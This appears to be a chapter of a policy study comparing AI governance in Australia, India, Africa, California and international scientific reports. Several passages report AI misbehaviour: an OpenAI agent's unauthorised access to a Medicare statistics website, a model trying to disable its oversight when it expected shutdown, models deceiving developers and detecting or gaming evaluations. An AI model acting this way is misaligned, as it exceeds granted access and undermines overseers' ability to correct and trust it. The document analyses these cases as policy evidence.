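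The objection about general-purpose models was the strongest, since the burden of a rule depends heavily on how many harmless uses it covers. The objection to regulating procedures was less convincing. The commissioners themselves described how Australia sets design rules that cars must meet before anyone may import them, because waiting for defective cars to crash would be inadequate. They accepted that AI might sometimes need similar treatment, but first wanted proof that other laws had failed. The Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, had suggested reviewing existing laws and preparing the guardrails at the same time. The commissioners replied that nobody could design the guardrails well without the reviews. That is a fair point about drafting, but people would have remained exposed to any gaps in the law while regulators finished their reviews.

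The commissioners' evidence on cost did not fully support their conclusion. Businesses told them that uncertainty about the guardrails was discouraging investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know what stage the proposal had reached, how long it might take and what would count as high-risk. The government could have ended this uncertainty by either passing the guardrails or dropping them. The commissioners also reported that Australian firms seemed slower to adopt AI than firms abroad, but said it was unclear how much of this was due to policy. Their figure of 4.3 per cent is the gain from AI as a whole and does not show how much of that gain the guardrails would have prevented.

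The industry department and the Productivity Commission both based their arguments on growth. The department thought people would use AI more if rules made them trust it, while the commission thought firms would use it more if they faced fewer rules. Neither had measured the effect it assumed rules would have on AI use.

### What the National AI Plan kept and dropped

The Australian Government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, eight days before the Productivity Commission finished its report. The plan dropped the AI Act and the compulsory guardrails. It kept the guardrails as voluntary guidance, which officials had by then condensed into six practices. *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, still maintained that Australia could not gain from AI "if people do not trust it", but ministers now expected existing law to provide that trust.

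Ministers also created an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, to test advanced models and advise regulators. They ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, a tougher position on developers than the British government's.

Critics objected to the plan's order of priorities as well as the lack of a law. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* said safety appeared only in the plan's seventh, eighth and ninth actions, after the economic ones. The University of Melbourne article *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* called the decision not to legislate out of step with public opinion.

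The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the senators on 1 April 2026, more than sixteen months after their report. It grouped their recommendations by subject and described its existing policies under each heading, without saying which recommendations it accepted or rejected. It called the country's legal framework "robust", nineteen months after its own officials had called it not fit for purpose. Parliament had passed some relevant laws, including the one on sexual images and a first set of privacy reforms, but these were too narrow to explain the change.

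Politics explains the outcome better. Ed Husic, the industry minister who had championed the guardrails, lost his place in the cabinet after the May 2025 election. The treasurer had meanwhile put an economic question to the Productivity Commission, an economic agency. The commission probably influenced the outcome, since it had asked for a pause four months before the plan, but the government it was advising had already made productivity a priority.

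### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government found out in September, when OpenAI told it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said the breach was unintentional.

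Within days of the breach, ministers were considering a law that would make AI companies report such incidents (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). Albanese used the breach to argue for global safeguards, while experts called for stronger rules at home (Pearlman, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). The breach also exposed weaknesses in the government's own cyber defences, which no AI law would have fixed.

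Albanese's department then carried out a rapid review with the security agencies and the new AI Safety Institute. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Readers cannot compare the recommendations with the evidence for them. The recommendations are more tentative than the headlines. One is to "consider" compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cases where an AI system misbehaves without any cyber attack. Another is to prepare options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm.

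Ministers went further in public. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported plans for a regulator, and Information Age mentioned "significant penalties". Seven months earlier, the government had told the Senate that its AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. In late November, officials were still weighing the new duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

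The 2024 guardrails probably would not have stopped the breach, because they were meant for people who develop or use AI in Australia, and OpenAI builds and tests its models mainly in the United States. A duty to report would at least have shortened the months the government went without knowing about the breach. The Productivity Commission had foreseen that existing law might forbid a harm but leave it unclear who is responsible when an AI system causes it. The proposed offence deals with this problem. Laws against hacking generally apply only when somebody meant to break in, and apparently nobody did in this case.

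The government has therefore reopened the question of an AI law but has not returned to the senators' answer. As in other crises, ministers acted on the danger that had just embarrassed them. A rule about reporting rogue agents would do very little for a woman rejected for a job by a biased program.

### India's choice of existing law

In March 2024 India's IT ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users, a stricter requirement than anything Australia proposed. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry withdrew the requirement two weeks later.

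The ministry later asked a committee of experts for a longer-term approach. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it, and the ministry published the result, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, on 5 November 2025. The committee set out seven principles, which it called sutras and adapted from an earlier report for India's central bank:

- trust as the foundation
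- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that are understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The committee's third and most distinctive principle is that, other things being equal, India should prefer responsible innovation to caution. Australia's Productivity Commission similarly advised treating any AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

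Ravindran's committee thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. The police can already prosecute a fraudster who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone, for example, and India's data protection law covers companies that train AI on personal data without consent. The committee identified some gaps, including copyright and how far the Information Technology Act of 2000 applies to AI developers. It proposed targeted amendments, voluntary commitments by companies and a national database of AI incidents. It left the government free to legislate later if new risks appeared.

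Relying on existing law left a larger gap in protection in India than in Australia. India's parliament had passed the data protection law in 2023, but its main duties were not yet in force when the committee reported. The government issued the rules nine days later and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them, so part of the protection the committee was counting on will mostly not apply until 2027.

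The committee wanted India to assess risk from evidence of harm in India rather than simply copy foreign lists. It gave particular attention to discrimination, child safety and deepfakes that target women, and also listed national security and loss of control. It treated exclusion as a danger too. People who speak one of India's smaller languages may get little from a model trained mostly on English, and a start-up that can't afford computing power can't build a better one. The committee therefore began its recommendations with infrastructure, including the government's scheme to rent out about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices.

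For oversight, it proposed a group of ministries and regulators to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise them, and a central role for the AI Safety Institute that the government had announced in January 2025. The most forceful measure since then came in February 2026, when the government amended its rules for online platforms. Platforms must now label AI-generated images, video and audio, and must remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order instead of 36. The government made these changes under the act of 2000, without a vote on a new law. Existing law can thus be quite demanding when it gives ministers broad powers to write rules, but Parliament then has less opportunity to examine those rules.

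### African strategies and the fear of being left behind

India's combination of ambition and concern about exclusion is common among developing countries. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, looked for it in official documents from Africa. They read national AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its implementation plans.

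All 14 strategies got the top rating for development. The ratings for safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give comparatively little attention to AI safety, but their ratings support a milder conclusion, since half of the strategies scored above medium. Their stronger finding is that the governments wrote about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and hardly at all about a few foreign companies gaining too much power or about advanced systems that people cannot control.

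The ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement, and the researchers left out some material because of language barriers. A government may also express more concern in a strategy than in a speech, or less. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its public statements scored low. The study's epigraph is a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." The study covers only African countries, so it can't show that this worry about falling behind is especially African. The French and Swedish commissions had much the same worry, though their countries are far richer.

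Iluobe and Selvan partly accept the explanation that safety is a luxury governments can consider once people have electricity and clinics, but they object that some of the harms have already occurred. In Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tension. They also suggest a more practical reason, which is that a regulator knows roughly what to do about a privacy violation with an identifiable victim, but no African government can do much alone about the concentration of power in a few American and Chinese companies.

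### When fear of exclusion outweighs fear of harm

A country's dependence on imported AI seems to affect its choice of AI rules more than its wealth does. Australia, a rich country, dropped its guardrails for the sake of productivity, while Morocco, which is much poorer, was the most cautious government in the African study. A country that builds little advanced AI can't easily slow the technology's development, but it can delay its own use of it. Its ministers may then expect strict rules to deprive local firms of a useful tool while the developers carry on elsewhere. The Productivity Commission reasoned this way when it advised Australia to follow international standards rather than set its own. But there was no common standard to follow. By the commission's count, countries and American states with broad AI laws produced 35 per cent of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly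 rich countries, and those with no AI-specific law produced 49 per cent.

Ministers also have more to gain politically from addressing exclusion than most other AI harms, because they can announce what they have done. Opening a computing centre or training a million people makes news, while stopping a discriminatory program in testing does not. Other harms draw a political response when they have an obvious victim and someone to blame. Indian ministers who preferred innovation to restraint still imposed strict rules on deepfakes. The Australian government had not created an AI regulator despite hundreds of submissions and a Senate majority, but it promised one within two months of learning that a foreign company's agent had entered a government website.

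## California's frontier AI report and the law that followed it

California now has the kind of law that British ministers promised and Australian ministers dropped. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked three experts to advise him. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener. In its opening clauses, legislators praised the experts' report and copied several of its principles almost word for word. But Wiener had proposed most of the law's main ideas before the experts started work, so their report may have mattered mainly because it made Newsom willing to sign.

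### The veto of SB 1047

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to switch those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Outside auditors would have had to check the companies' safety protocols, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, criticised it, as JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported.

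In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also disliked applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and said that any rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

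These two demands are hard to meet together, because the most convincing evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe would come from one happening. Newsom left his experts to determine what other evidence would be enough.

### The three leads and their draft

The leads were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Supporters of the bill therefore had some reason to expect the report to play down the risks.

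The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced in December that it would publish a draft, invite comments and finish by the following summer, and it kept to this timetable. The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and non-profit groups. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had backed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many forecasts of AI catastrophe.

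Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They included a chapter on the criticisms they had received and acknowledged that they still disagreed with many of them. They did not name the critics, but some had published their comments. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers liability and insurance. The final report discusses lawsuits at length but recommends no rule on who should pay when a model causes harm, which had been one of the main disputes over SB 1047.

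### The case for acting before harm occurs

Bommasani and colleagues answered Newsom by broadening what counts as evidence. They wanted policymakers to consider historical cases, computer modelling, simulations and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that people can know a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

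The example supports the report's general point but makes the evidence on AI look stronger than it is. Physicists can predict an explosion from well-tested theory. The report itself describes methods for evaluating AI models as "nascent and ad hoc" and says experts disagree about whether the worst dangers are decades or months away. It also cites the Stern Review, a British study of climate change, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent of world output a year and that failing to do so could cost 5 to 20 per cent. The report gives no such estimate for AI, and probably no one could have produced a credible one.

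The report's warnings were conditional. It said that powerful AI without safeguards "could" cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, and that if the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right, "and we are uncertain if they will be", the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely serious. It gave no probability or date. Its recommendations fit this uncertainty well, because most of them would make companies reveal what they know or help outsiders find out more. Such measures impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small and give early warning if it turns out to be large, so they partly avoid the evidence dilemma.

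### Tobacco, oil and the internet

Tobacco was one of the report's three main historical cases. In the 1950s researchers found strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but they stressed in public that the science was uncertain. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". South Dakota legislators had considered requiring a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

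Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy. Even so, the companies kept telling the public that such forecasts were speculative.

The report's internet case is about delay. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had known about the weaknesses for years, but the government prosecuted Morris and left the underlying design much as it was. The report put the cost of this missed opportunity at "millions of dollars annually", then cited consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which for the United States would be at least $250 billion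 a year.

These comparisons suggest a different response than comparisons with the Manhattan Project or the moon landing do. A reader who thinks of tobacco will want to see the companies' files. The report cautioned that AI companies might not share the tobacco industry's motives, and several commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. The report's evidence supports the objection, since much of it comes from warnings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about their own products. But the companies still choose what to reveal. A 2024 index of 14 developers, compiled by a team that included Bommasani, gave them an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society.

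The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. In all three, the people who warned early were right, so the cases cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. The French commission of 2024, which wanted to reassure its readers, had chosen an unfounded fear, that fast trains would blind their passengers. The California report did add three shorter cases, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, in which regulation worked without ruining an industry. Carmakers resisted seat belts, and in 1984 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but the belts now save thousands of lives a year.

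### "Trust but verify"

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy summed up its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase President Reagan often used about arms control with the Soviet Union. It argued that policy should start from what developers disclose, because they know the most about their models, and that others should be able to check those disclosures. It also called for protecting employees who report dangers and independent researchers, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service for testing a model's safety. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection for independent researchers in 2024.

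The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also does not "argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", whereas the American commission of 2021 had sent Congress complete draft laws. This restraint was politically useful. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and most legislators had voted for it, so a verdict on the bill would have embarrassed one side or the other. A list of principles let Wiener write a new bill and Newsom sign it without either admitting that he had been wrong. But it also let legislators leave out a principle and still claim to be following the report.

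### How the evidence changed between March and June

The final report gave a stronger account of severe risks than the draft released for comment. It said evidence had grown "even since the release of the draft" that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of the models.

The report's newest evidence included OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report also cited experiments in which models deceived their developers. One OpenAI model tried to disable its oversight in 5 per cent of tests in which it had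 indications that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The report described these effects as "currently benign" but possible signs of later harm.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was not fully revised to reflect the new evidence. A page before presenting it, the report still calls the evidence for these risks "inconclusive". The two statements are compatible, since evidence can grow without settling a question, but a legislator could quote one to support a strict law or the other to oppose any law.

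The main recommendations hardly changed between the draft and the final version. *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, listed the draft's main points as outside verification, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. All three are in the final version. The working group could reasonably say that this advice made sense at either level of evidence. But if stronger evidence of a danger does not change the recommendations, readers cannot tell what evidence would justify going further, such as giving the state power to stop a release.

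### From eight principles to SB 53

Wiener introduced his new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the draft appeared, and expanded it in July to cover published safety protocols, testing and risk assessments. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report had "perhaps" given him the green light. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which readers can compare with the report's eight principles.

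| Principle in the report | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Balance benefits and material risks | Puts the heaviest duties on a few rich developers | Close |
| Use many kinds of evidence | Covers foreseeable catastrophes as well as past harm | Close |
| Build in safety early | Requires plans for risks from models used inside the company | Partial |
| Set clear standards and verify safety claims | Makes developers publish and follow a safety framework | Partial |
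| Increase transparency | Requires a public report with each new model | Partial |
| Protect whistleblowers, support outside evaluation and share information publicly | Does the first and last | Partial |
| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Sets deadlines for reporting the most serious ones | Close but narrow |
| Choose thresholds that suit the purpose | Uses computing power and revenue, with annual reviews | Weak |

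The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

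A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company covered by this rule, far below the EU's highest fines. Companies also write their own frameworks, so a company that commits to little is less likely to violate its framework.

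**Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also report incidents, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. They had also advised starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, but the legislators chose a very narrow one, under which most kinds of incident count only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe happens. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The 2026 intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics site, which apparently hurt nobody, would probably not have qualified.

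**Whistleblowers.** The new protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors or most other staff, who must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. For the employees it covers, the law solves a problem the report had identified. Someone who reported a company for breaking its own safety policy might have had no protection, because breaking the policy was not illegal. Large developers now have a legal duty to follow their published frameworks, so breaking the policy is usually illegal.

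Legislators departed furthest from the report in choosing which companies to cover. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against using computing power alone, and had called general measures of a company's size "generally undesirable". Their example was DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a highly influential model. Adding a revenue test avoids relying on computing power alone, but makes it easier for a company like DeepSeek to escape the main duties. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future.

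Newsom had given much the same reason for vetoing SB 1047, yet he later signed a bill that defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The later bill left out SB 1047's audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and its new state board, which suggests that these burdens had troubled him at least as much as the threshold.

The clause on reviewing the law's thresholds is the best evidence of the report's direct influence. It requires the state's technology department to consider each year whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues had highlighted the same three considerations in the same order. Most of the law's larger ideas come from the older SB 1047, which included published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower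 protection and a public computing cluster.

### The missing outside check

The report's sixth principle names "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments. Legislators copied this sentence into the law's findings but removed "third-party evaluations". Under the law, a large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and say how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not have to hire any. The law also does not protect independent researchers from companies that want to stop them testing a model.

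Legislators therefore enacted more of the "trust" than the "verify". The state can punish a company for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but only if somebody discovers that it is false. The law relies mainly on employees for this, and they can reveal only what people inside the company already know. An outside evaluator might find a danger the company missed.

The omission also weakens the use of the tobacco case. The report had concluded from that case that disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can publish information and still mislead people about what it means.

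### Supporters, opponents and Washington

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic endorsed it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The state's chamber of commerce and two other industry associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Industry groups generally preferred a single national standard to separate state rules.

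AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), from the business law firm Goodwin, similarly described the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), from Davis Wright Tremaine, another business law firm, said that legislators had adopted "key elements" of the experts' report.

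The legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. This helps explain why a developer could support the law, and it limits how much the law changes. The law still requires more than Britain does, but its main immediate effect is to stop companies from quietly abandoning their promises and to make less open competitors publish too.

The federal government has tried to limit state laws of this kind. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the experts' report as an answer to President Trump's bill. The report's revised historical cases said more about state and federal power. The tobacco case described weaker federal rules overriding states that wanted to do more, which was also an argument against the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove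 the ban from the bill.

Trump tried another approach in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the justice department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not overturn SB 53 by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. California's legislators had prepared for an act of Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and developers may report incidents under a federal system instead if the state finds that system at least as strict. New York's governor signed a similar law that same month, so a challenge to California's approach would now affect more than one state.

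It is too early to judge how well the law works, because the first official summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. They will combine and anonymise the cases, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public computing cluster is further behind, because even planning it required legislators to approve funding first.

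### What other states' committees discussed

California's attention to catastrophic risk is unusual among American states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 of them had published at least one report. They read one report from each of these states. Fifteen committees gave responsible governance as a reason for their work, 11 gave economic growth and 10 gave better government services.

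Migineishvili and colleagues first compared how the committees discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. They gave each report no points for leaving a subject out, one for mentioning it briefly and two for discussing it in depth. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

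They then compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 mostly academic documents. They counted any mention of a risk, however short.

| Risk | Share of catalogued documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
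| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

Migineishvili and colleagues give the figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 13 per cent in their text but 16 per cent in their table. The table is probably right, because 16 per cent corresponds to three of the 18 reports, while no whole number of reports gives 13 per cent.

The study shows what these committees chose to write about, but it is weaker evidence that they neglected serious dangers. The catalogue consists of documents that set out to classify AI risks, so it covers more of them than a report on how state agencies might use chatbots. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They did not interview committee members, who may have discussed risks that they left out of their reports. One researcher matched the risks to the catalogue, consulting the others when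 necessary. Their test for a notable difference was also lenient. With about two dozen risks to compare, chance could have produced some of the smaller gaps, though it is very unlikely to explain a gap between 48 per cent and zero.

The dates of the reports also matter. Vermont's committee reported in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and most of the others reported in 2023 or 2024, before much of the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues added to their final version was available.

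The study's entry for California is a 2023 report on how the state government could use generative AI. The 2025 report is missing, possibly because the researchers stopped searching in each state once they had found a committee. It would have counted under both of the first two risks in the table, so the figure of zero does not hold for every official report a state has requested. Newsom had asked his experts about the most powerful models and how to reduce their risks, while the committees in the study more often started from jobs, growth and the state's use of AI, and wrote mainly about those.

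## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Most American state committees wrote nothing about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, but two international scientific bodies have made such systems one of their main subjects. The first writes the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British project in 2023. The second is a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. Both summarise research for governments but don't recommend policy, so nobody can judge them by counting adopted recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped review California's report, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

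### A yearly report that began at Bletchley

The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to commission a report on what scientists knew about the most advanced general-purpose AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the Delhi summit.

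Nearly a hundred experts, most of them academics, contributed to the 2025 edition. They summarised published research and sent drafts to companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. The UK government says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that the chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". Taken literally, these statements conflict, since a comment that changes the text has influenced it. But no government or company could insist on a change, because Bengio had the final say.

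Pouget and colleagues pointed out a drawback of this method in 2024. Companies keep much of the newest information about AI to themselves, and the report could not draw on confidential data. Published research also ages quickly. Work on the first full edition stopped in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult reasoning tests. Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. His team has since issued short updates between editions.

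### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 edition gave the name "evidence dilemma" to a problem that runs through nearly every report on AI. Governments must choose between acting on early signs and waiting for proof. New abilities can appear suddenly, and developers sometimes discover them only after training a model. Researchers then need time to measure the effects. According to the automatic transcript published by UN Transcripts, Bengio told reporters in July 2026 that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two. Developers release better models in the meantime, so the best evidence tends to describe AI that people are already replacing. But a long wait can leave governments without a remedy, since no rule can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

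Whether it is cheaper to act now or wait for proof depends on how likely the proof is to come before the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the danger is real. Acting now costs $1 billion. Waiting costs an average of $100 million if proof always arrives in time, because officials then pay for the safeguard in only one case out of ten, and $2 billion if it always arrives too late. Waiting is cheaper on average only if a real danger has more than about a 53 per cent chance of being proved before it does harm.

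The calculation also assumes that the early safeguard works. If it would prevent only half of the loss, acting now costs $2 billion on average, including the losses it fails to prevent, and waiting costs no more than that even if the proof always comes too late. Two officials can therefore agree about how likely a danger is but disagree about whether to act, because one expects a timely warning or doubts that anybody knows yet what would help.

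The 2025 edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can decide in advance what they will do if a test reveals a particular ability, which saves time once the evidence arrives. Governments can also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the safeguard. California's experts took a related approach by broadening what counts as evidence. All of these approaches depend on good tests, and tests have become less reliable as models have learned to recognise them.

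### How the writers express doubt

The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

This is more informative than a compromise sentence, because it shows legislators that specialists disagree. But the report does not give the number of experts in each camp. "Some" could mean that 5 per cent of specialists expect a disaster or that 45 per cent do, and a government might reasonably respond differently in each case.

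The report's forecast of progress had a similar weakness. It said that AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This was a fair summary of expert opinion, but almost no outcome could have proved it wrong, and it gave ministers little help in deciding which pace to prepare for.

The 2026 edition has a more specific passage on biological weapons. It reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests, though a hurried reader may take it to mean that the danger is probable. The companies' decision to add safeguards is evidence that they took the possibility seriously, but it does not show how large the risk was.

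Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that when a moderator in Delhi asked what had changed between the two editions, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents, which can work by themselves for extended periods. The second *International AI Safety Report* still judged that current systems could not cause a lasting loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant ways. It also reported that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and finding loopholes in evaluations. This weakens the reassuring part of the earlier passage, because researchers rely on evaluations to know what current systems can't do.

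The second edition was also narrower. The first had covered privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the second concentrated on newer dangers from the most capable models, partly because the UN panel was going to study AI more broadly. The narrower scope allowed those dangers to be covered in more depth, but it did not address the complaint Ireland's representative made in 2024 that the tone was too negative.

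### Which governments backed each edition

| Edition | Government support |
|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN; Ireland's recorded a dissent about tone |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | About 30 countries and organisations, including Britain, China and the EU; the United States declined |

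Backing an edition meant taking part in the process, but it did not commit a government to accept every finding or act on any of them. The American refusal still mattered because most of the leading AI companies are American. Trump administration officials had commented on a draft, but it is unclear whether they objected to the contents or wanted no part in international reports on AI safety. The second explanation is more likely, because the text had changed only moderately between editions, while a new American administration had taken office.

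### "Very likely" and other slippery words

Supporters of both AI bodies often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. The panel tries to avoid vague forecasts by giving its terms fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
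| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The climate scientists also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. They can therefore express high confidence in a finding without giving it a probability.

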